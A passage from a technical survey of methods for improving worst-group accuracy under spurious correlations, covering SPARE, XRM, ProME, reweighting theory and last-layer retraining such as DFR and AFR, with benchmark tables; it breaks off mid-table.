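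The table gives worst-group accuracy from Yang and colleagues' comparison. Their version of Colored MNIST has five classes of two digits each, and 99.5% of its training images are bias-aligned. Training compute is relative to ERM and excludes hyperparameter search.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6% | 47.7% | 0.0% | 1× |
| GEORGE | 76.2% | 54.9% | 76.4% | 2× |
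| EIIL | 83.5% | 81.7% | 72.8% | 1× |
| JTT | 83.1% | 81.5% | 74.5% | 5–6× |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 90.3% | 83.0% | 1× |
| Group DRO, true groups | 89.9% | 88.9% | 78.5% | 1× |

SPARE did better than the other methods on all three datasets, and better than group DRO with the true groups. It takes less compute than JTT because it changes how often each example appears without making the training set larger. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 96.2%, compared with 90.6% for JTT.

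Better groups explain only part of SPARE's lead over JTT. When Yang and colleagues applied JTT's upweighting to SPARE's groups, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.2%. This suggests that the groups added 3 points and SPARE's sampling added another 5, but results varied by about 3.5 points between runs, so the 3-point gain could be noise. The comparison with GEORGE is stronger evidence that SPARE's groups help. Group DRO scored 87.6% with SPARE's clusters and 76.2% with GEORGE's, although GEORGE had no group labels for tuning.

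Yang and colleagues did use group labels for SPARE on these benchmarks, choosing when to cluster by checking the clusters against a group-labelled validation set. This choice is narrower than JTT's, since they considered only the first two epochs, while JTT's best stopping point ranges from epoch 1 to epoch 60.

### Green leaves and insects

Yang and colleagues tested whether SPARE could find a spurious feature that nobody had planted, using Restricted ImageNet, a dataset of ordinary photographs in nine broad classes. The dataset has no group labels, so they inspected the clusters by eye after 2, 4, 6 and 8 epochs. They focused mainly on clusters that the network often assigned to another class, and noticed that it misclassified many frogs as insects.

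By epoch 8, the insect class had split into two clusters, and the images in one of them shared an obvious feature, a green leaf. A heat map of the pixels behind the network's predictions also highlighted the leaf, both then and at the end of training. The clusters separated later than on Waterbirds, probably because this network started from random weights instead of pretrained ones.

Yang and colleagues then labelled the backgrounds of the insects and frogs by hand to measure the results, and used these labels to tune the competing methods. Here, recall is the share of minority examples that each method identified.

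| Method | Recall | Minority insects, accuracy | Minority frogs, accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | | 91.7% | 80.8% | 96.0% |
| EIIL | 78.8% | 88.3% | 69.2% | 93.1% |
| JTT | 82.6% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| GEORGE | 85.4% | 89.4% | 80.8% | 94.8% |
| SPARE | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.3% | 95.4% |

JTT improved accuracy on the frogs as much as SPARE did, but its accuracy on minority insects fell by almost 17 points. The frog results rest on very few photographs. All the percentages in that column would fit a test group of 26 images, in which case the improvement from 80.8% to 92.3% means three more frogs were classified correctly. The discovery of the leaf is the stronger result, though a person had to recognise what the images in the cluster had in common.

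### Mistakes on images the network hasn't seen

Mistakes are more informative when the network can't avoid them by memorising the training images. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) train two copies of a network, each on a random half of the training data, so every image is new to one of them. If that network misclassifies the image, the image probably goes against the rule the network learned from its own half.

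This alone isn't enough, because an ordinary network on Waterbirds gets more than half of the new images in the worst group right. So XRM makes the networks more biased as they train. At each step, it may replace an image's label with the prediction of the network that hasn't trained on that image. With two classes, the probability of replacement is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the network's confidence in its prediction. If the network predicts "landbird" with 95% confidence for a waterbird on land, the label becomes "landbird" with a probability of 90%. The other network then trains on the wrong label, which strengthens its reliance on the background. Its own mistakes affect the first network in the same way. At the start of training, both networks have low confidence in their predictions, so few labels change.

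When training ends, XRM marks every image that either network misclassifies. Combining these marks with the class labels gives two groups per class. The same procedure works on validation images, so a developer can tune the second model on inferred groups. For the two networks, Pezeshki and colleagues choose the settings that result in the most changed labels, because each change reflects a confident mistake on a new image.

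Group DRO with XRM's groups had a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. Its average across these two datasets plus MultiNLI and CivilComments was 80.4%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO with human labels. XRM uses no group labels at any stage, which is important because other methods can depend heavily on them for validation. According to figures that Pezeshki and colleagues collected, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 86.7% to 71.2% without a group-labelled validation set, and EIIL's falls from 78.7% to 64.5%.

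XRM also found patterns in CIFAR-10 that resemble the green leaf. The unmarked planes were mostly against blue sky and the unmarked deer on green landscapes, while the marked ones had less typical backgrounds.

### Repeated mistakes, half-and-half splits and blurred images

Three methods from 2026 again change the signal used to find hidden groups. The neural classification trees of Garg and colleagues still use mistakes, but do so repeatedly. After one to three epochs, the method splits each class into an easy branch, with the examples the network got right, and a hard branch, with the rest. The network then trains to predict both the class and the branch, and the method can use its mistakes on this task to split every branch again. With $C$ classes, stage $t$ has $C\cdot 2^{t-1}$ branches. The branches remain part of the finished classifier, so each prediction shows which branch the network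 placed the image in.

After the second stage, 82.2% of landbirds on water and 74.4% of waterbirds on land were in the hard branch of their class. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, with no group labels. A third stage didn't help on either dataset and lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 82.0%.

Garg and colleagues decide when to stop dividing by using the lowest validation accuracy among the second-stage branches. This measure tracked true worst-group accuracy closely on Waterbirds and CelebA, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.92. The correlation was only 0.43 on a digit dataset where the rare group was the digit 8. ERM already classified about 94% of the worst group correctly on that dataset, so early mistakes were a poor guide to that group.

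*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses distance instead of mistakes. It averages the features of each class to get a *prototype*, then measures each example's *margin*, which is how much closer the example is to its own class's prototype than to the other class's. After five epochs, it splits the training set into two environments, one containing the half with the smallest margins and the other containing the rest. Further training penalises differences in loss between the two environments.

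Splitting at the median avoids having to choose a threshold, but it limits how pure the environments can be. Bias-conflicting images are 5% of Waterbirds, so even if all of them land in the lower half, they make up only 10% of that half. Wang and colleagues report a share of 68%, but this appears to describe a sample of test images, where bias-conflicting images are about ten times as common.

ProME's worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. Most of the gain on Waterbirds seems to come from a last step, in which Wang and colleagues refit the final layer on group-labelled validation data. When they refitted it on the training data instead, worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. Their other comparisons on Waterbirds also suggest this. The final result was 91.6% when they split by loss and 90.3% when they split by margin. It was 90.7% when they removed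 the penalty, so that the environments had no effect on training.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* uses a signal that remains after the network has fitted every training image. It blurs each image enough to remove fine detail but keep the main shapes and colours, and flags the image if the network's prediction changes. The flagged and unflagged images in each class form two groups, and the groups then appear equally often in the second model's training.

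| Group | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Landbird on water | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% |
| Landbird on land | 7.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 3.5% |

The two rare groups have almost the same rate, whereas JTT found 87.5% of one and 37% of the other. Unlike JTT, the blur test seems to avoid confusing a rare class with a misleading background. Rebalancing with these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% in the paper's single run, compared with 85.8% when the same procedure used the true groups.

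According to the paper, the network memorises the rare images one by one, which makes its predictions for them easy to change. Another possibility is that blurring removes the details of the bird but leaves the background colour, so predictions that depended on the bird change. Both explanations fit Waterbirds, but the second would make the method less general. If the spurious feature were a fine detail, such as a small watermark, blurring would remove it, and the method would probably flag the bias-aligned images instead.

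### How the signals differ

| Method | Signal | When the method reads it | Groups it can separate | Use of group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Mistakes on training images | At a tuned stopping point | 2 | Validation |
| GEORGE | Features | End of training | Several per class | None |
| EIIL | Violation of invariance | Best before training is complete | 2 | Validation |
| SPARE | Outputs | First 1–2 epochs if pretrained | Several per class | Validation, but optional |
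| XRM | Mistakes on held-out images | End of training | 2 per class | None |
| Classification trees | Repeated mistakes | End of each stage | 2 per class, then 4 | None |
| ProME | Distance from class averages | After 5 epochs | 2 | Validation, including the final layer |
| Perturbation sensitivity | Changed prediction after blurring | End of training | 2 per class | None |

Identifying hidden groups at the end of training removes the need to find the right epoch, the setting JTT most needs group labels to choose. GEORGE shows that waiting until the end works less well if the final features mix the groups together. XRM avoids this problem by making its networks more biased throughout training, and the blur test avoids it by measuring something other than how well the model fits the data.

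Separating more than two groups per class makes little difference on Waterbirds or CelebA, where each class has only two. The five-class Colored MNIST has five colours in each class. Garg and colleagues' trees put the four rare colours in one hard branch and reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.9%, while SPARE could cluster them separately and reached 83.0%. The two methods differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the clusters alone, but SPARE's lead over JTT also grows to 21 points on UrbanCars, where each class has two spurious features.

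## Does giving examples more weight change what a large network learns?

Almost all the methods described so far end by giving some training examples more weight than others. It isn't obvious why this should change what a large network learns. Once a network fits every training example, there is almost no loss left to weight. Group DRO had this problem on CelebA, and it applies to JTT too. JTT multiplies the loss on some examples by 100, but if the network already fits those examples, the result is still close to zero.

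When a small model can't fit every training image, the example weights determine which ones it gets wrong. A large network can fit them all, so the weights can only affect the path that gradient descent takes, and they may not affect where it ends.

### Why the weights drop out

A short calculation shows what happens in a linear model, which predicts the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. Assume that the training data is *separable*, meaning that some $\theta$ classifies every example correctly. Each example has a positive weight $w_i$, and the loss is exponential, which is almost the same as the usual logistic loss once the model fits the examples well:

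$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, e^{-y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i}$$

This loss has no minimum. If $\theta$ separates the data, $2\theta$ makes every term smaller, so gradient descent keeps making $\theta$ longer. The predictions depend only on its direction. So write $\theta = Ru$, where $R$ is the length and $u$ has length 1, and let $\gamma_i = y_i\,u\cdot x_i$. The margin of example $i$ is then $R\gamma_i$, and its term in the loss is

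$$w_i\, e^{-R\gamma_i} = e^{-(R\gamma_i - \log w_i)}$$

Giving an example a weight of 100 has the same effect as reducing its margin by $\log 100$, or about 4.6. That reduction stays fixed while the margins grow with $R$. Suppose one example has a weight of 100 and $\gamma = 0.2$, and another has a weight of 1 and $\gamma = 0.1$. When $R$ is 10, the first contributes 37 times as much to the loss as the second. At 46 they contribute equally, and at 100 the second contributes 220 times as much as the first.

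The same reasoning gives the best direction for a long $\theta$. Let $\gamma_{\min}(u)$ be the smallest of the $\gamma_i$. The loss is at least $w_{\min}e^{-R\gamma_{\min}}$ and at most $n\,w_{\max}e^{-R\gamma_{\min}}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $-R$ gives

$$\gamma_{\min}(u) - \frac{\log(n\,w_{\max})}{R} \;\le\; -\frac{\log L}{R} \;\le\; \gamma_{\min}(u) - \frac{\log w_{\min}}{R}$$

As $R$ grows, both ends approach $\gamma_{\min}(u)$. The direction with the lowest loss is then the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible:

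$$\hat u = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert = 1}\; \min_i\; y_i\,u\cdot x_i$$

This is the *maximum-margin* direction, and it doesn't depend on the weights.

The calculation doesn't prove that gradient descent gets there. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it does when all examples have equal weight, and that it gets there very slowly. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the result to unequal weights. After $t$ steps, the distance from the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times

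$$\frac{\log n + D_{\text{KL}}(p^*\,\Vert\,w) + M}{\gamma^*\log t}$$

Here $\gamma^*$ is the largest possible minimum margin, and $M$ limits how extreme the weights can be. The vector $p^*$ shows how much the maximum-margin solution depends on each example, and is nonzero only for the examples closest to the boundary. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the weights are from $p^*$. The weights affect the size of the bound but not its limit, which is zero. Upweighting the examples closest to the boundary can help the model reach the unweighted solution sooner.

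Weights can still matter in practice because of the $\log t$ in the bound. Halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from 1,000 to a million.

### How quickly the effect fades in real networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, looked for the same behaviour in networks that the proofs don't cover. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. The weights ranged from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect.

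The networks also mostly agreed about individual images. For a typical test image, 82% of the 17 weightings gave the same label. Among networks with the same weighting but different random starting points, 78% did. Each weighting's label was a majority vote of nine networks, which favors the first figure, but the weights clearly made little difference.

But the effect can last well beyond a normal training run. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT to recognise paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers usually train BERT on such tasks for three or four.

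Some changes to training made the weights matter for longer:

- A penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.
- In a residual network, some effect remained after 1,000 epochs, but it disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer. ResNet-50, the usual network for Waterbirds and CelebA, has batch normalisation, so weights may matter for longer on those benchmarks than the theory suggests.
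- Removing some of the images of one class changed the predictions lastingly, in favour of the other class. Giving the remaining images more weight to compensate did not reverse the change.

These experiments weighted whole classes in data with no known spurious feature. They show that the effect of weights can fade, but they don't measure what happens to the worst group.

### Weights that change during training

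Group DRO changes its weights at every step, so results about fixed weights don't apply to it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers both fixed and changing weights. It defines *generalised reweighting* as any method that gives example $i$ a weight $q_i^{(t)}$ at step $t$ and takes a step to reduce the weighted loss. Group DRO fits this definition, as does JTT's second stage, where the weights are constant.

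Their simplest theorem concerns a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. Each step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\big(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i - y_i\big)\,x_i$$

Each step only adds multiples of the training inputs to $\theta$, whatever the weights are. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination of them, added to the starting parameters, fits all $n$ labels. Training must therefore converge to those parameters if the loss goes to zero. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all produced the same parameters.

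They then proved that a very wide network behaves almost the same way. At any test input, the difference between the reweighted network and the ERM network shrinks to zero as the width grows. This requires several conditions:

- The network is fully connected, and so wide that training barely changes its internal features.
- Each example's weight settles on a positive value. CVaR DRO may not meet this condition, because it gives most examples no weight at any one step.
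- The learning rate is small, and training continues without early stopping.

With the logistic loss, the proof covers linear models but not wide networks trained without a penalty, because the networks' parameters grow without limit and the networks eventually stop behaving like linear models. For networks trained with a penalty, a separate proof shows that if the training loss still gets very low, the predictions match those of a maximum-margin model wherever that model is confident enough. A penalty therefore changes little unless it is strong enough to make the network fit its training data noticeably worse.

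The paper's title makes a broader claim than its theorems support. Real networks change their features during training, and most reweighting experiments stop early or use a strong penalty. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge both limits, but reply that in many realistic applications these methods have not clearly beaten ERM, even with early stopping.

### Memorising the rare examples through noise

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) worked out when a maximum-margin solution is bad for rare groups. In their setup, each input consists of a core feature, a spurious feature and a long vector of random noise. The noise vectors of any two examples are almost at right angles, so the model can memorise an example, which here means correcting its prediction for that example by putting weight along the example's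 noise vector, with almost no effect on any other prediction.

The maximum-margin direction is also the direction of the shortest $\theta$ that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Each memorised example makes $\theta$ longer, so gradient descent favours whichever feature leaves fewer examples to memorise:

- A model that uses only the spurious feature has to memorise the bias-conflicting examples. The squared length it needs grows in proportion to their number.
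- A model that uses only the core feature has to memorise every example in which that feature is too noisy. The squared length it needs grows in proportion to the size of the whole training set.

When the core feature is noisy and bias-conflicting examples are rare, the model relies on the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues proved that in one such setting, with at most one bias-conflicting example in 2,001 and enough noise features, the model misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group, with or without reweighting. The model can use noise features to memorise examples. In a similar setting without them, reweighting keeps worst-group error below a quarter.

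The argument also shows why repeating an image doesn't help. If an image of a waterbird on land is repeated 100 times, every copy contains the same noise, so a network that memorises one copy fits them all.

Idrissi and colleagues ran a version of this problem with one spurious feature, one core feature and 1,200 noise features. The spurious feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, which means that it matches the label in 90% of examples, and its scale is four times that of the core feature. Their core feature is much cleaner than the one in the theorem. On its own it would misclassify only about one example in 100 billion, so a nearly perfect rule is available. They compared three ways of training, averaging over eight random seeds:

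| Training | What the model relies on | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | The spurious feature for most examples, and noise for the bias-conflicting ones | Poor |
| Subsampling, which cuts every group to the size of the smallest | The core feature | Good |
| Reweighting, so that all groups appear equally often | The core feature at first | Good only with careful early stopping |

The ERM model's predictions show the memorisation. The model is correct in a small patch around each bias-conflicting training example but wrong in the region surrounding that patch. A new example from the same group is likely to fall outside these patches and be misclassified.

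Subsampling works because it changes the share of examples a model must memorise if it relies on a single feature. Cutting each of the four groups in Waterbirds to 56 images leaves 224, and a model that used only the background would have to memorise half of them. On the full training set, it would have to memorise only 240 of 4,795 images. Reweighting keeps all 4,795, so the model would still have to memorise only 240.

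Sagawa and colleagues saw the same contrast on CelebA, where they trained networks of different widths:

| Network | Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest, can't fit all the training data | Reweighted | 74.4% |
| Wide enough to fit all the training data | Reweighted | Under 40% |
| Wide | Subsampled to 3.4% of the data | 84.9% |

The narrow reweighted network and the wide subsampled one had almost the same average accuracy, about 89%. The subsampled network was 10 points more accurate on the worst group, even though subsampling discarded more than 96% of the photographs. Subsampling does need group labels to determine which photographs to discard.

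### How reweighting can still work

JTT and group DRO do raise worst-group accuracy, so their experiments must break one of the theorems' assumptions. Early stopping can do this, because the weights have their full effect at the start of training. A strong penalty can too, because it limits the length $R$, so a fixed reduction of 4.6 in an example's margin still matters. The JTT experiments on Waterbirds used such a penalty.

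Byrd and Lipton point out that the effect of a weight depends on how strong the penalty is, and that developers have no rule for choosing the penalty for a given weight. The effect also depends on when training stops, and developers have no rule for choosing that either. JTT's factor of 100 therefore has no fixed effect, and developers have to tune it together with the other settings. This is one reason these methods depend so much on a validation set, usually one with group labels.

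Changing the loss function could remove this dependence. Suppose that the loss falls like $1/m^\alpha$ as the margin $m$ grows, instead of exponentially. Then

$$\frac{w}{m^\alpha} = \frac{1}{(w^{-1/\alpha}\,m)^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a weight of 100 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 100, and this effect doesn't fade as the margins grow. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved that gradient descent tends to the maximum-margin direction for a large family of losses that fall faster than any power of $m$, but not for losses with heavier tails. Zhai and colleagues suggest such a heavier-tailed loss as one option, though the evidence they cite for it concerns linear classifiers.

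The way a method applies its weights also makes a difference in practice. When Yang and colleagues tried three second stages on SPARE's groups for Waterbirds, average accuracy differed as well as worst-group accuracy:

| Second stage | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JTT's upsampling | 86.2% ± 3.6 | 92.0% |
| Group DRO | 87.6% ± 0.8 | 89.4% |
| SPARE's importance sampling | 91.6% ± 0.8 | 96.2% |

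How much more often each example is sampled may matter more than whether a method uses sampling or scales the loss, as group DRO does. JTT and SPARE both make some examples appear more often, but JTT did worst. It upsamples by a single factor, while SPARE adjusts the sampling rate to the size of each cluster.

The theory also applies to sampling, because every example stays in the training set. Idrissi and colleagues also reweighted by sampling, and the benefit faded with long training. SPARE's advantage probably comes from the part of training before the network has fully fitted the data.

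### Choosing a subset instead

If removing examples has a more lasting effect than reweighting them, a two-stage method could use its first stage to decide what to remove. Fazla and Hashemi do this without group labels. They argue that the usual ways of choosing informative examples fail here, because the spurious feature dominates the loss. A common-looking bird can seem difficult simply because of its background. So they score the difficulty of the spurious and core features separately:

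1. Train a *spurious model* for a tenth of the usual number of epochs. After each epoch, give example $i$ the weight $\exp(-\ell_i/\text{median}(\ell))$, where $\ell_i$ is its loss. Easy examples gain influence, which makes the model more biased.
2. Freeze this model and train a *core model* on what it leaves unexplained, using a product of experts as Sanh and colleagues did.
3. Give each example two scores, its average loss over training under each model.
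4. Cluster the examples into two groups by how their loss under the spurious model changed over time. The high-loss group should contain most of the bias-conflicting examples.
5. Fill the subset from the high-loss group first. If there is room left, add examples from the other group, using their core scores.
6. Train a new model on the subset by ERM, with weights only to balance the classes.

In step 5, if the subset is at least 40% of the data, the method adds the examples with the easiest core features. The reasoning is that an image with an obvious background and a hard-to-recognise bird teaches the network to use the background. With a smaller subset, taking only the easiest examples would leave too little variety, so the method divides the examples into 50 equal bins by core score and draws evenly from all of them. On Colored MNIST, it takes the easiest examples whatever the subset's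 size.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy for subsets of different sizes. MetaShift consists of photos of cats and dogs indoors or outdoors, and this version of UrbanCars has only the background as a spurious feature.

| Share of training data | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (ERM with balanced classes) | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| 80% | 83.7% | 62.1% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
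| 60% | 83.5% | 70.8% | 79.4% | 80.4% |
| 40% | 88.6% | 75.8% | 82.6% | 81.9% |
| 20% | 90.6% | 85.3% | 76.9% | 83.6% |
| 10% | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

A random 10% of Waterbirds gave only 62.2%, so the choice of images matters as well as the number. The group sizes explain the pattern in the Waterbirds column. A 10% subset has about 480 images, so if it includes all 240 bias-conflicting images, they make up half of it and the background no longer predicts the label. They can make up at most a quarter of a 20% subset and 6% of an 80% subset. UrbanCars has the same share of bias-conflicting images and shows the same steady decline as the subset grows.

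The best size therefore depends on how common bias-conflicting examples are, which a developer without group labels doesn't know. Fazla and Hashemi let the user choose the size. The high-loss cluster from step 4 could provide an estimate, if it is accurate.

The core score seems to contribute little on Waterbirds, where Fazla and Hashemi's method draws evenly from equal bins, which is close to drawing at random. With the true group labels, their method scored 92.1%, while a simpler method that filled the subset at random scored 92.7%. The core score seems to matter much more on Colored MNIST, where their method picks the easiest digits. With the true group labels, their method scored 88.3% and random filling scored 71.7%, although the random result varied widely between runs.

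Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8% with the 10% subset. The 20% subset looks like a better compromise, because average accuracy was 96.7% and worst-group accuracy was only 1.3 points lower than with the 10% subset.

Using a tenth of the data doesn't reduce the computation needed for training. Scoring the examples takes about 1.1 times as much computation as an ordinary training run, and the final model then trains on the subset for ten times as many epochs, so it takes as many steps as it would on the full dataset. But the subset can be reused with other networks. One chosen with ResNet-50 also raised the worst-group accuracy of three other networks on Waterbirds by 8 to 16 points.

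On Waterbirds, the final model makes 3,000 passes over about 480 images with no early stopping. A benefit from weights alone could well have faded by then, so the result fits the idea that removing examples changes where training ends. The test isn't clean, though, because the model also had a penalty 1,000 times the usual strength. The spurious feature in all four image datasets was known in advance, so the experiments don't show how well the method chooses examples when the bias is unknown.

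## Is it enough to retrain the last layer?

Most of the second stages described so far train a whole network. If the first network can already recognise the bird but gives that information too little weight, retraining only its last layer could be enough. In ResNet-50, that layer bases its prediction on weighted sums of 2,048 features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that ordinary training often produces good core features and goes wrong mainly in these last weights.

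### Birds on a grey background

They trained ResNet-50 by ERM on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They then tested each network on ordinary test images and on images of the same birds on a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
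| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row trained on no mismatched images, and it misclassified most of the worst group. Yet when the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained only on birds without backgrounds. It had learned the bird features, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

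These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes many birds, so they may have learned the bird features before training on Waterbirds began. A second set of tests avoided this problem by training a smaller network without pretraining. Each image joined two pictures, as in the images of Shah and colleagues. The top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the spurious feature. The bottom half, the core feature, was another digit (7 or 9), a piece of clothing (coat or dress) or a photograph (car or truck). The top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

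Kirichenko and colleagues froze the network and fitted a new linear classifier to its features to find out what it had encoded, using images in which the two halves were unrelated. When the top half matched the label in every training image, the original network's worst-group accuracy was 0%, as Shah and colleagues would predict. But the new classifier still predicted the core feature with high accuracy for digits and clothing. It failed only for cars and trucks, where the core feature was hardest relative to the spurious one. When the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, the new classifier came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three datasets.

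So simplicity bias does not always keep a network from learning the core feature. The shuffling test used by Shah and colleagues shows which features a network's predictions depend on, but it can't show whether an earlier layer encodes a feature that the predictions don't use. On the joined images, the core feature was hard to recover only when the spurious feature was both far simpler and a perfect predictor. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have built artificial datasets on which networks fail to encode a useful feature.

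### Deep Feature Reweighting

Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting or DFR, turns this test into a repair:

1. Train a network by ERM on the full training set, with no reweighting.
2. Take a separate set of images with group labels (in practice, the validation set). Keep all of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
3. Discard the network's last layer and fit a new one to the features of these images by logistic regression.
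4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with different random samples, and average the weights.

The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images, so each fit uses only 532. With 2,048 features, a linear classifier could easily fit so few images by relying on irrelevant features. DFR therefore adds a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. It tunes only the penalty's strength, using half of the validation set, and then does the final fit using the whole set.

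The images used to refit the last layer have to be new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues got much worse results when they used training data, probably because the network had already memorised the rare images there. DFR also balances the groups by removing images, which has a longer-lasting effect than weighting them.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average |
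|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Without using group labels for the training set, DFR roughly matches group DRO on three datasets and falls 3 points short of it on MultiNLI. The refit also takes only minutes on a single graphics processor once the features have been computed, even with the 1.2 million images of a stylised version of ImageNet.

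DFR uses group labels to fit its classifier, while JTT uses them only for tuning, so DFR gets more from each label. On Waterbirds, DFR also gets better data, because the validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) refitted the last layer on half of that set without any balancing and reached 88.0%.

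### Why the last layer favours the background

Simplicity bias can act within the last layer, even when the features are good. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps its weight vector $w$ as short as the margins allow. They rewrite the squared length as

$$\lVert w\rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

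where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the features along direction $k$, and $v_k$ measures how much the classifier's output relies on that direction. If the features vary nine times as much with the background as with the bird, relying on the bird to the same degree costs nine times as much. A classifier with a penalty on large weights has the same preference.

*Whitening* removes it by rescaling the features so that they vary equally in every direction. This raised the worst-group accuracy of a class-balanced linear classifier by 13.5 points on Waterbirds, without group labels. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where negation words may not be "simple" in this sense. Adding whitening to DFR helped only on Waterbirds. Holstege and colleagues used a validation set with 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced fit had at most 52 images, which probably left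 more room for improvement than usual.

### Weights from the first model's confidence

Automatic Feature Reweighting, or AFR, replaces DFR's group labels with a signal from the network itself. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network by ERM on 80% of the training set until it converges. They then run it on the other 20% and refit the last layer on those examples, giving example $i$ the weight

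$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct label, and $\gamma$ sets how much more weight goes to examples the network predicted poorly. The factor $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in the same class, which compensates for class imbalance. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

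Suppose that $\gamma$ is 4.4 and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for a waterbird on water and 0.10 for a waterbird on land. Their weights are proportional to $e^{-4.18} = 0.015$ and $e^{-0.44} = 0.644$, so the second image has 42 times the weight of the first. The ratio between the weights of two images in the same class cannot exceed $e^{4.4}$, or about 81, which limits the influence of a mislabelled image. With this $\gamma$, the two bias-conflicting groups in Waterbirds carry 46% of the total weight, compared with 5% before weighting and 39% after JTT's upweighting.

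Like XRM, AFR uses predictions on images that the network hasn't trained on, so it doesn't need to stop training the first model at a carefully chosen point, as JTT does. On average, AFR used 6% more compute than ERM, while JTT used 205% more.

AFR's worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. AFR uses group labels only to choose its settings, and it may need very few. On Waterbirds, about five labelled validation images gave AFR nearly its full gain, whereas DFR did worse than ERM when fitted to so few.

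AFR's result on CelebA is 6 points below DFR's. AFR gives too much weight to the second-worst group, which is 14 times as large as the worst one, blond men. JTT's error set had a similar problem with blond women. Qiu and colleagues also trained a neural network to compute balanced weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels. It couldn't balance the groups either, which suggests that the predictions don't contain enough information. When they used the true groups to set the weights, refitting the last layer reached 86%.

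### Mistakes, disagreements and losses

LaBonte and colleagues select a small number of held-out examples instead of weighting them all. They then fine-tune the existing last layer on these examples, with the classes balanced. They compared several ways of choosing:

- *Mistakes* are the examples with the highest loss, under either the final network or a copy saved early in training.
- *Disagreements* are the examples on which two models' predicted probabilities differ most. The two models are the final network and either its early copy or a version of itself with dropout in the last layer.

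Finding disagreements doesn't require knowing the right answers, so only the selected examples need labels. In some cases 20 labels were enough. Choosing the number of examples and other settings still required group labels, but 1% of the usual number was enough.

| Examples used for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
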